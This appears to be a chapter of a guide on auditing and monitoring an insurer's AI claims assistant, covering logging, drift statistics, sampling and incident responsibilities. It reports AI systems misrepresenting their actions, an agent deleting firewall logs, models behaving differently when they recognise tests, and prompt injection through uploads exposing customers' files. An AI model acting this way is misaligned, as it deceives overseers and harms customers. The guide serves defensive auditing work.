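The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions. An honest mistake can mislead an investigator just as badly. For example, the assistant may write "I have refunded the second $45 payment" after the refund tool has returned an error. The insurer therefore needs a second record from the system the assistant acted on, the payment ledger, and should check each record for refunds missing from the other. A refund that appears only in the assistant's log probably never reached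 the customer. One that appears only in the ledger is more worrying, because someone else may be using the assistant's account or part of the assistant's logging may have stopped.

This check fails if the assistant can alter both records. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The claims assistant's account should have no permission to edit or delete any log, including its own.

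### Logs that had expired or never existed

Incident responders say that organisations often discover too late that they lack the records they need. Saul (2026) reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that his team's customers at Amazon Web Services lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of agents' decisions. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes a similar pattern in a Help Net Security interview about staff who use AI services without approval, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. She says clients have taken three days to report that they couldn't find the logs she asked for, or had never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services usually disappear first, she says, and these are often the clearest evidence of what data left and when.

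Both speakers work for companies that sell security or cloud services, and neither gives a count. The evidence about ordinary logs is firmer. After the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached US agencies through a software supplier, several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The government set new logging rules in 2021. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the required level by the August 2023 deadline. If large agencies under a direct order struggled with ordinary logs, an insurer shouldn't assume that its newer AI logs are complete.

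It can find out with little effort. Saul recommends having analysts practise pulling the evidence for a simulated incident. An auditor could pick one refund from five months ago, ask for the whole record shown above, and time how long it takes to arrive.

### How long to keep them

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, sets the current minimum for how long US federal agencies must keep logs. Logs must be immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, though retrieval may require a step such as loading them from an archive. The memo also covers systems that third parties run for an agency. It replaces the 2021 rules, which had asked for 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber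 Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. Vought writes that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

The memo doesn't bind an insurer, and it is a loose guide for two reasons. Its scale for measuring progress doesn't match its own minimum, since a system with only three months of searchable logs can reach "Advanced", the highest level with a deadline. Its list of what logs must support covers identities, network addresses, changes of privilege and access to data, but not prompts or model outputs, so an agency could meet most of the memo's requirements and still be unable to explain what a chatbot told a citizen.

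Saul ties retention to the time it takes to detect an incident, advising teams to check that they keep logs for at least the mean. IBM's *They stole… what?* recommends at least 90 days on similar grounds, for logs of which files people opened. But a mean is a poor target, because many faults last longer. Take the insurer's quarterly audit from the previous section, with a 60% chance of finding a given fault each time and a mean delay of 105 days. If audits are the only way faults come to light, the chance that a fault began before the oldest surviving log is:

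| Retention | Chance that the start of the fault is gone |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 40% |
| 105 days (the mean delay) | 36% |
| 180 days | 16% |
| 365 days | 2.5% |

If the logs don't go back to the start of a fault, the insurer can't tell what change introduced it or count everyone it affected. Keeping logs for a year is a sensible target for this assistant, and storage should cost little. If a full record takes 100 kilobytes, 200,000 conversations a month come to about 240 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop, though photographs of damaged roofs would add a good deal more. Logs also keep expiring during an investigation, so the response plan should specify who can suspend deletion, and that person should do it on the first day.

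### Tamper evidence, clocks and links between companies

SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness questionnaire whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its artifacts, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. A common way to get closer to proof is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. The logging software computes each record's fingerprint from that record *r* and the fingerprint before it:

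*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone changes the refund in record 500 from $450 to $45, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute them all. To guard against this, the insurer copies the latest fingerprint every hour to a store that different administrators control. The chain can then show that a record hasn't changed since the last copy, but not that it was true when the software wrote it, which is another reason to compare the record with the ledger.

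CISA's August 2026 logging guide treats the logging system itself as a possible target for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA also cautions against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in a security analytics platform, since the platform may trim or reformat records as it takes them in. It classes AI output in the logging process as derived data, not as an authoritative record. If the insurer's SOC uses a model to summarise suspicious conversations, it therefore still needs to keep the original conversations.

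Investigators reconstruct an incident by putting events in time order, so the clocks on different systems need to agree. In the sample record, the refund tool accepted the request at 14:42:11.904. If the payment company's clock runs six seconds slow, its ledger shows the refund before the customer complained, and an investigator may suspect an intruder. Vought's memo requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. The insurer can ask the same of its suppliers and have everyone record times in UTC.

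Even with accurate clocks, the companies can't tell from timestamps alone which of several refunds in the same minute belongs to which conversation, so they need shared identifiers. The insurer logs the provider's response identifier (P-7f3a), which the provider can use to find its own record of the request, and the refund number (F-30977), which the payment company can use to find the transfer. Rao and colleagues' study of monitoring lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties practitioners face. If one company drops an identifier, every company after it loses the link. The contracts determine whether the other companies must hand over their records.

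### The conflict with privacy

The complete record also contains sensitive material. Customers tell the claims assistant about injuries, debts and burglaries, and OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data. Keeping records longer helps investigators, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

One compromise is to split the record. Identifiers, times, versions, permissions and amounts reveal comparatively little about a customer's life, so the insurer can keep them for the full year. It can store the text of the conversation separately, delete it sooner, and suspend deletion for any conversation under investigation. The hash chain can still be verified after the text is deleted if it covers a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. The insurer should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value with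 the text, or someone could recover a short message by guessing. But if a fault is discovered after the text is deleted, the insurer will still have a record that the assistant issued a refund but not of the conversation that led to it.

Automatic redaction can destroy evidence too. A filter that blanks out every bank account number protects customers, but it also removes the fraudster's account number from the record of a prompt injection.

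Some customers forbid any retention. An employer that buys group cover might insist that the insurer store nothing its staff type. An investigator then has only the tool calls and the ledger, and the insurer could reasonably give the assistant fewer permissions in those conversations, such as no refunds without a person's approval. An insurer might impose the same condition on its model provider, in which case the insurer's copy may be the only one.

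Limits on staff access hinder an investigation less. An analyst can request one conversation, give a reason and receive access for a few hours, while the system logs the request. Vought's memo puts this "just in time" access at the top level of its scale. It works for a known complaint but doesn't help much with finding problems nobody has reported, which involves looking across thousands of conversations.

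Aggregated analysis is an attempt to study conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and an automated check looks for any remaining personal details. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

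At the insurer, such a system might show that 900 customers a month ask about the same confusing fee, or that a new group of conversations all use one odd phrase to request refunds. A rare fault, such as the one that exposes a stranger's file 20 times a month, is harder to find because its cases may fall below the minimum group size or be absorbed into larger groups about roofs and cars. Staff also can't tell from a group description what happened to one policyholder, so aggregated analysis reduces how many conversations they need to read but doesn't replace the underlying record.

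### NIST's plans for logging guidance

NIST's report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, includes plans for guidance on these records. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to examine how monitoring and logging should change to help detect and investigate AI incidents. The work could lead to an update of SP 800-92, NIST's guide to log management, or to additional resources alongside it. The new guidance would cover model life-cycle events, telemetry, forensic evidence and provenance (where data and models came from). Separate work could set common concepts and practices for tracing what an AI system did.

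SP 800-92 has had no meaningful revision in two decades, according to Mondaq, so an update would be overdue. Workshop participants also recommended common formats for documenting incidents and better practices for preserving evidence, ExecutiveGov reports. Like the planned update of SP 800-61, this work has no deadline, and NIST says its scope will depend on feedback. For now, insurers that deploy an assistant have to choose their own fields and retention periods.

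## Checking the live system

Once an auditor has the records, she can examine the claims assistant itself. Test results apply only to the configuration she tested, so she first establishes what is running and what it can do. She then studies how it behaves, and finally checks whether the defences and alerts around it work.

### Configuration and permissions

The auditor compares the running configuration with the one the insurer last approved, which is release 88 in the sample record. She takes the running values from the live system, not the release notes. She gets the model version from recent responses and the system prompt from a logged request, since the software may add text to the prompt that developers keep on file. She also lists the tools, databases, filter versions and refund limit. She repeats the comparison on several servers because a half-finished update can leave one customer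 in ten talking to an older version.

Each difference needs an explanation. Someone may have changed a setting without approval, an approved change may never have reached the live system, or the provider may have updated the model. The insurer should decide which configuration it wants before testing begins, because otherwise the auditor may spend a week testing the wrong one.

She lists the permissions the insurer approved for the assistant's account, those the account has, and those it used in the past 90 days. Any permission the account has without approval is a finding. An approved permission that the account did not use in that time is a candidate for removal, although one meant for storm season might sit idle for a quarter. She does the same for the staff who can edit the prompt and for the keys the assistant uses to reach other services. RAND recommends access controls and encryption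 for such keys. An over-broad key can let an attacker move from the agent into other services, according to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that use tools.

The sample record lists the account as able to read only the logged-in customer's file, but it doesn't show whether the insurer enforces that limit with a database rule or only with a sentence in the system prompt. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted generator of code and tells operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The auditor can apply this by leaving the model out of the test. She logs in as one invented customer and uses the assistant's account to request another invented customer's file directly from the database. If the database returns the file, only the model's good behaviour protects real customers. She repeats the test on document search, which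 can return documents that the user has no right to see.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases that covers core tasks and past failures. Software runs the set whenever the model version, prompt template, search ranking or main body of documents changes. Auditors repeat the run even if nobody has reported a change. They compare whether the answers meet the same constraints, not whether the wording matches. The assistant may phrase its answer differently, but it must quote the right policy terms and must still refuse to discuss a neighbour's claim.

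A simple statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, helps to find the cases that need a person's attention. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing the customer to a person or issuing a refund. The drift between two versions is the share of requests for which the type changes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

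If the type of outcome changes for 12 of 400 test requests, *D* is 3%, and someone reads those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. But *D* doesn't count a refund of $450 where the old version paid $45, because both outcomes are refunds. The auditor therefore also has to score whether each answer is correct.

Random variation complicates the comparison. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That may be right, but an unchanged model that fails occasionally could also produce one pass and one failure. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, two runs will give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The auditor should run each important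 test perhaps 20 times, and compare the current version with itself to learn how large *D* is when nothing has changed.

A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time. Developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 400 requests may improve those answers and no others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends refreshing test sets periodically with new examples. The auditor could reuse some old cases to compare results with earlier years and withhold some new ones from the product team.

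### Measuring drift

The fixed set keeps the questions constant, so it can't reveal that customers have started to ask different ones. A common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. The auditor sorts conversations into bins and compares each bin's current share *a* with its share *e* in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

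Suppose the insurer uses three bins.

| Subject | Reference share *e* | Current share *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of a claim | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Size of a payment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term can be negative, and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

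By industry convention, a value under 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. On that scale the insurer would do nothing, although refund requests have risen by half. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the cut-offs have no statistical basis, since their error rates depend on the number of bins and the sample sizes. Ba recommends a test by Yurdakul and Naranjo. The test multiplies the index by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of conversations in the reference period and *m* the number in the current one. It then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins.

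For three bins, the result exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. With 100 conversations from each period, an index of 0.063 gives 50 × 0.063, or about 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 from each it gives about 157, which could not. In one of Ba's invented examples, a bank's chatbot sees balance enquiries rise from 25% to 33% of its traffic. The index is only 0.036, yet with 5,000 messages a week the test detects the change easily. (Another of his examples contains a slip. He gives an index of 0.061 for shares that actually produce about 0.20, which the conventional bands would have called a moderate change.)

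Large samples cause the opposite problem. At 200,000 conversations a month, the test would flag a shift of half a percentage point from refunds to claim progress, which is too small to matter much. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, argue that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that significance tests are doubtful at the sample sizes banks have. They propose measures of the size of a shift, including the overlap between the two distributions. In the example the overlap is 90% (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, the smaller share in each row), which is easier to explain to a claims manager than 0.063. The insurer would do well to decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and to use the test only to rule out chance. Repeating a test at the 5% level every week also gives a 93% chance of at least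 one false alarm in a year, as Ba notes.

The index has blind spots that no choice of threshold removes:

- It doesn't reveal why the shares moved. More refund requests could mean a billing error, a fraud ring or a new rule for sorting conversations.
- It doesn't measure harm. Customers may ask exactly what they asked last year while the assistant's answers get worse. Applying the index to outcomes as well as subjects helps, but a wrong answer and a right one can still land in the same bin.
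- It misses causes outside the measured data. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a marketing model whose inputs stay stable while the agent who makes the sales calls affects the results.
- It barely responds to rare events. If a type of conversation goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the bin adds only about 0.002.
- It is undefined when a bin is empty in one period, which happens whenever customers raise an entirely new subject. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for such cases.

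Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn against watching only an average. If one group of applicants becomes riskier and another safer, the average risk may stay the same.

### Reading conversations, and what zero findings mean

To find out whether the assistant is treating customers properly, a reviewer has to compare each conversation with its tool calls and the payment ledger. The reviewer needs a written definition of a violation before starting, because the number of violations found depends on it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) runs models on the same prompts many times and reports failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish.

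Suppose the assistant shows a stranger's file in 1 conversation out of 10,000. If a reader picks one conversation at random, the chance that it is clean is 1 − *p*, where *p* = 0.0001. The chance that *n* random conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, that has to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With *p* = 0.0001, the auditor has to read about 30,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

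The same equation gives an upper limit on the rate when she finds nothing. If she reads *n* conversations, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, the rate at which she would still find nothing 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, since ln 0.01 is about −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general form, which lets clinical researchers choose their own confidence level.

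An auditor who reads 500 conversations and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.6%. At 200,000 conversations a month, a rate just under that would still affect almost 1,200 customers.

The rule rests on two assumptions that audits often break. One is that the reader recognises every violation she sees. If she overlooks half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A second reader can estimate the share she misses by rereading some of the conversations without seeing her marks. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. New kinds of fault are harder to recognise from one instance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that reviewers will catch any new type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times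 in the sample, but acknowledges that they could miss a rarer one. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the insurer would need to sample about 157,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least ten cases.

The other assumption is that the sample was drawn at random from the conversations the conclusion covers. A clean sample from May isn't evidence about June, and one drawn by the product team may leave out the awkward cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that they were counts of different things. One was based on repeated attempts at a single task, while another was based on a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. An audit report should state how many conversations the auditor read, how the auditor chose them and what counted as a violation.

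### Weighting the sample by risk

Few insurers will pay someone to read 30,000 conversations. With risk-weighted sampling, the auditor uses what she already knows to sample more heavily where violations are likely. She might favour conversations with an uploaded document, a refund close to the limit, a filter that fired, a later complaint, or a tool that the insurer has connected since the last audit.

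Suppose 10,000 of the month's 200,000 conversations include an upload, and these contain 16 of the month's 20 violations. If she reads 2,000 of the 10,000 at random, she has an 80% chance of missing each of the 16 violations. Her chance of missing all of them is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so she has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If she read 2,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole month, her chance would be only 18%.

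Because she has over-sampled the risky group, she has to count each case as the number of conversations it represents, rather than divide violations by conversations read. If she reads a fifth of the uploads and finds three violations, she estimates 15 in that group.

Suppose the auditor also reads 1,000 of the other 190,000 conversations and finds no violations. By the rule of three, the violation rate there could still be up to 0.3%, or 570 violations. Weighting the sample by risk helps her find faults, but it is a poor way to establish that the rest of the traffic is clean, and it works only if she has guessed correctly where the risk lies. She should always keep part of the sample random, because it can turn up violations where she didn't expect them.

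### Using models to grade and to probe

A language model can read all 200,000 conversations. Suppose a grading model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. It would flag 18 of the 20 violations and about 2,000 clean conversations. People would then read about 2,000 conversations instead of 30,000, and would find nearly all the violations instead of about three. (Live alerts have the same problem with false alarms, which the next section covers.) Those percentages have to come from comparing the model's grades with those of human readers, not from the vendor's marketing.

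People grade a few hundred conversations without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets of grades. The sample must include conversations the model passed, because otherwise the comparison can't show which violations it misses. Here is an invented result for 400 conversations chosen to include many violations.

| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 34 | 18 |
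| Model passed it | 6 | 342 |

The model agrees with people on 376 of the 400 conversations, or 94%, but a model that passed everything would agree on 90%. Separate results for violations and clean conversations are more useful. The model caught 34 of 40 violations (85%) and wrongly flagged 18 of 360 clean conversations (5%). Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graded at random with the same overall rates. Here *p*ₑ is 0.796 and κ is about 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The insurer should repeat the exercise when it changes the grading model or its instructions. It should also have two people grade some of the same conversations, because a model can't consistently match people who disagree with each other.

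Models can also probe a system by holding new conversations with it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that does this in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a description in ordinary language of a situation to test.
2. An "auditor" model builds the scene. It plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the model under test, the target, tries to use. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
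3. A "judge" model picks out relevant quotations from the transcript, then scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user. There are 36 by default.
4. People read the most worrying transcripts and improve the seeds.

The first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Most tested a model's general character, such as whether it would deceive its operators. An insurer would write its own seeds. One might have the auditor model pose as a policyholder's sister who urgently needs a medical report and grows more distressed each time the assistant refuses.

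The judges are imperfect. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models more favourably than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10. Anthropic recommends calibrating the judge against transcripts that people have reviewed. An insurer could also choose a judge from a company other than the one that made its assistant's model.

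Average scores depend on which seeds the researcher chose, so they are useful only for comparison. The insurer can't tell from a high score how many customers the assistant deceives. But if prompt version 42 scores worse than version 41 on the same seeds, with the same auditor and judge, the insurer has a good reason to read the transcripts before releasing version 42.

Newer versions have made the tool more suitable for checking a complete product. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor model. The third version separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each one, Anthropic says. An add-on called Dish runs the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software, and a companion tool, Bloom, examines a single behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that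 the results will look more neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. (Experiments on how often human and automated auditors find planted faults come up later, with the other studies.)

### When a model recognises the test

Many capable models can tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour. Rao and colleagues give this as one reason to keep measuring systems after release. If the assistant is more careful in tests than with customers, its test results will overstate its safety. The rule of three doesn't correct for this, because 3,000 test conversations without a violation put an upper limit on the violation rate in tests, not in live use.

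Automated auditors are quite easy to recognize. Anthropic found that messages from Petri's auditor model used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people's chats and contained nearly six times as many questions per message. Anthropic reports that the realism filter and rewritten seeds in Petri 2.0 together cut recognition of tests by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But that figure counts only cases where the model stated its suspicion, so the effect on unstated suspicion is unknown. The changes also made some of the bait so subtle that models missed it, which could make a model look safer than it is.

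In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger measured realism without relying on the target model to state that it was being tested. They showed a judge model one test transcript and one real one and asked which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the test would pass as real half the time. Ordinary Petri transcripts of coding tasks passed 4.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the figure rose to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic tests. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it comes from only 50 audits per condition, so it doesn't settle whether recognizing a test changes behavior in other models and tasks. Their attempts to make chat tests more realistic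 failed, which is discouraging for anyone testing a claims assistant.

Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes labelled real coding sessions as tests, and it was most suspicious of real conversations that were harmful or strange. So a remark about being tested doesn't prove that the model would misbehave outside a test.

The insurer has an advantage over a laboratory because it has records of real use. The auditor can search the test transcripts for signs that the assistant identified them as tests, and report those results separately. She can then compare the tests with similar live conversations. If the assistant refuses 98% of requests for another person's file in tests but 80% in live use, she should act on the live figure once she has checked that the requests are comparable. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has built software on top of Petri to simulate realistic deployments. For the most serious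 harms, the insurer should rely on limits in the database and the payment tool, which work the same way whether or not the model treats a conversation as a test.

### Simulated attacks and alert checks

The auditor shouldn't attack the live assistant, since a successful attack could expose a real customer's file. She needs a copy with the same configuration, invented customers, a dummy payment ledger and no connection to outside systems. Before testing, she checks that the copy's settings match the live ones.

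Her attacks should cover each route into the system. She can type a malicious request, hide an instruction in an uploaded receipt, plant one in a policy document that the assistant searches, or ask for a small refund fifty times. She repeats each attack many times, as a patient fraudster would.

The auditor should also test what happens if an attack tricks the model. In the safe copy of the system, a short script can replace the model and send the harmful tool call. If the payment tool rejects a $5,000 refund from the script, it will also reject one from a tricked model. This test takes minutes and gives a firmer result than hundreds of attempts to trick the model.

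The auditor should test alerts in the live environment, because the copy may not be connected to the SOC. She arranges a harmless event, such as a burst of one-cent refunds to an invented customer, and tells only the head of the SOC. She notes when the event entered the log, when the rule matched, when the alert appeared on an analyst's screen and when somebody opened it. If nobody responds, these times show which step failed. For example, the rule may have matched but sent its alert to a former employee. With the SOC head's agreement, she should also briefly interrupt a log feed to check that someone notices when the data stops.

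### Rating, assigning and retesting findings

Some findings can't wait for the report. If the auditor finds evidence that the assistant has already exposed a customer's file, she calls the SOC that day. She rates the other findings by how much harm the fault could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, how easily the fault occurs and whether another control would catch it. She gives each finding one owner and a deadline.

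A badly written finding might read: "Access controls around the AI assistant should be strengthened in line with best practice. Priority: medium. Owner: IT." Nobody could use this to identify the fault, fix it, or check the fix. Here is the same fault written up properly, with invented details.

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fault | An instruction hidden in an upload can make the assistant open another customer's file. |
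| Criterion | The assistant may read only the logged-in customer's file. |
| Test and result | On 5 October 2026, in a safe copy of release 88, 6 of 50 uploads with a hidden instruction succeeded. |
| Evidence | Test conversations A-101 to A-150; export of the live account's permissions |
| Cause | The database lets the account read every file. Only the system prompt sets the limit. |
| Possible harm | Any policyholder could read strangers' medical reports. |
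| Not yet known | Whether this has happened to a real customer. The SOC began searching the logs on 5 October. |
| Rating | High: the exposure is irreversible, and nobody reviews replies before customers see them. |
| Owner and date | The claims systems manager turns off uploads today and restricts the account by 9 October. |
| Retest | An auditor requests a second customer's file directly through the account, then repeats the 50 uploads. |

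Knowing the cause matters most when choosing the repair. Without that knowledge, the manager might add a firmer sentence to the system prompt, rerun the 50 uploads, see no failures and close the finding. By the rule of three, 50 clean runs are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 clean runs, and the result would apply only to the kinds of hidden instruction tested. A database rule is much easier to verify, because the auditor can ask for a forbidden file directly and see the request fail. Someone other than the person who made the repair should do the retest, and the finding stays open until then. If the owner decides to live with the fault instead, a named manager should sign for the decision and set a date to reconsider it.

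An audit that only inspects documents can produce a tidy report based on policies, diagrams and interviews, with no evidence from the live system. Such a report quotes the refund limit from the approval form and gives no sample size, conversation identifiers or test times. Its findings mostly concern missing paperwork, so the owners can close them by writing more documents. Another sign is that the auditors never asked for access to the logs. Anyone who doubts an audit can ask the auditors to name one refund they traced from the customer's message to the payment ledger.

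## Dividing detection and triage between AI, security and vendor teams

On 5 October the auditor reported that an instruction hidden in an upload could make the claims assistant open another person's file. If an attacker tries this, the insurer wants to know within minutes. A SOC analyst will probably see the alert first, but may never have read a system prompt. The engineers who wrote the prompt would understand the conversation immediately, but they don't monitor alerts overnight. The provider holds part of the evidence. The insurer therefore has to settle beforehand who examines what and who makes the decisions.

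### What each team can see and decide

The AI team knows how the assistant normally behaves and when it was last changed. For example, its engineers know that the assistant usually opens one file per conversation, that refund requests rise after a storm, and that prompt version 42 went live at four o'clock. They can restore version 41 in minutes, but they can restore an earlier model only if the provider still offers it.

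SOC analysts see accounts, networks and attackers. They can tell that 30 customers with odd conversations all logged in from one network, or that somebody used the assistant's key from an unfamiliar server. They can lock accounts and revoke keys, though they may not know what else will stop working.

Staff outside the AI, security and vendor teams also have information needed for detection and triage. Fraud investigators may notice that nine refunds went to the same bank account, and privacy and legal staff know whether an exposed file counts as a breach. Complaints staff often hear of a fault before anyone else. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written by an expert panel for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, puts organisations that learn of incidents from user complaints on the lowest of four detection levels. Even at an insurer on the top level, the complaints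 desk should still report directly to the SOC, since customers will notice faults that no detection rule covers.

One of OWASP's cases shows how an incident can go unrecognised when AI and security teams each see only part of it. MathGPT, a prototype, solved maths problems by having GPT-3 write Python code and running it. Researchers found that a crafted prompt could make it print secret settings, including an access key. An AI engineer reading the log would see a strange maths question. A security analyst might see nothing until a stranger used the key, and would then have no reason to look at maths questions.

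Some AI incidents involve no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a rule about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger who relied on it. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, an In-Q-Tel slide deck (Brennen, 2026), 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The count ends before chatbots and prompt injection became widespread and includes only incidents that reached the media, so today's share could be quite different. The figure is still a good reason not to begin every triage by looking for an attacker.

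### A responsibility table for the claims assistant

Teams often divide the work with a RACI table, which lists who is responsible for each task (does the work), accountable for it (has the final say), consulted and informed. The Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP each publish an example. The table below adapts both to the claims assistant. The incident commander runs the response.

| Task | Does the work | Has the final say | Gives advice | Is kept informed |
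|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a new alert | SOC analyst on duty | Head of the SOC | AI engineer on call | Claims manager, if critical |
| Declare an incident | SOC analyst and AI engineer | Incident commander | Fraud team | Legal, communications |
| Investigate the assistant's behaviour | AI engineer | AI engineering lead | SOC, provider | Legal |
| Investigate accounts and networks | SOC analyst | Head of the SOC | AI engineer | Legal |
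| Take the assistant offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, claims manager | Communications |
| Get records from the provider | Vendor manager | Incident commander | Legal, AI engineer | SOC |
| Tell customers and the public | Communications | Head of legal | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Set the severity of each alert | SOC engineer | Claims systems manager | AI engineer, legal | Internal audit |
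| Write the closing report | AI engineer and SOC analyst | Incident commander | Legal, communications | Internal audit |

The coalition's main example has no column for the SOC. It assigns the work of declaring an incident to the AI engineer, which assumes that the engineer already knows about it. In a separate table on automated response playbooks, the SOC proposes severities and product managers approve them. This split is sensible because the claims department knows better than the SOC how much an hour without the assistant costs.

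The coalition also makes the AI engineer both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. In the table above, the engineering lead has the final say instead, because an engineer who wrote the prompt may be slow to suspect that it is at fault.

The coalition and OWASP disagree about who may switch the system off. The coalition gives the final say to the incident commander. OWASP gives the decision on a rollback or kill switch to a "model governance lead", but its own table puts rollback under the engineering lead and containment under the security lead. An insurer that copied both schemes would have four people with a claim to the decision and would discover the conflict during an incident. The incident commander is the best choice because only the commander's job includes hearing from every team. Saul adds that the authority should depend on the cost to the business, so a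 SOC analyst might be allowed to turn off uploads, while only the commander may turn off the whole assistant.

Each name in the table needs a backup and a second phone number. OWASP also recommends a channel outside the company's systems, such as Signal, because an intruder may be reading the internal chat.

### From audit finding to alert

The auditor's finding describes a fault, but a night-shift analyst needs to know what happened and what to do. The insurer turns the finding into an alert with that information by answering the questions in this invented example.

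| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Audit finding of 5 October 2026 on hidden instructions in uploads |
| Signal | The database log of files requested by "claims-assistant-live", matched to the logged-in customer through the conversation identifier |
| Rule | Alert on any request for a file that this customer has no right to see |
| Severity | Critical if the database returned the file; medium if it refused |
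| Route | Critical: page the SOC analyst and the AI engineer on call. Medium: SOC queue |
| First responder | SOC analyst on duty |
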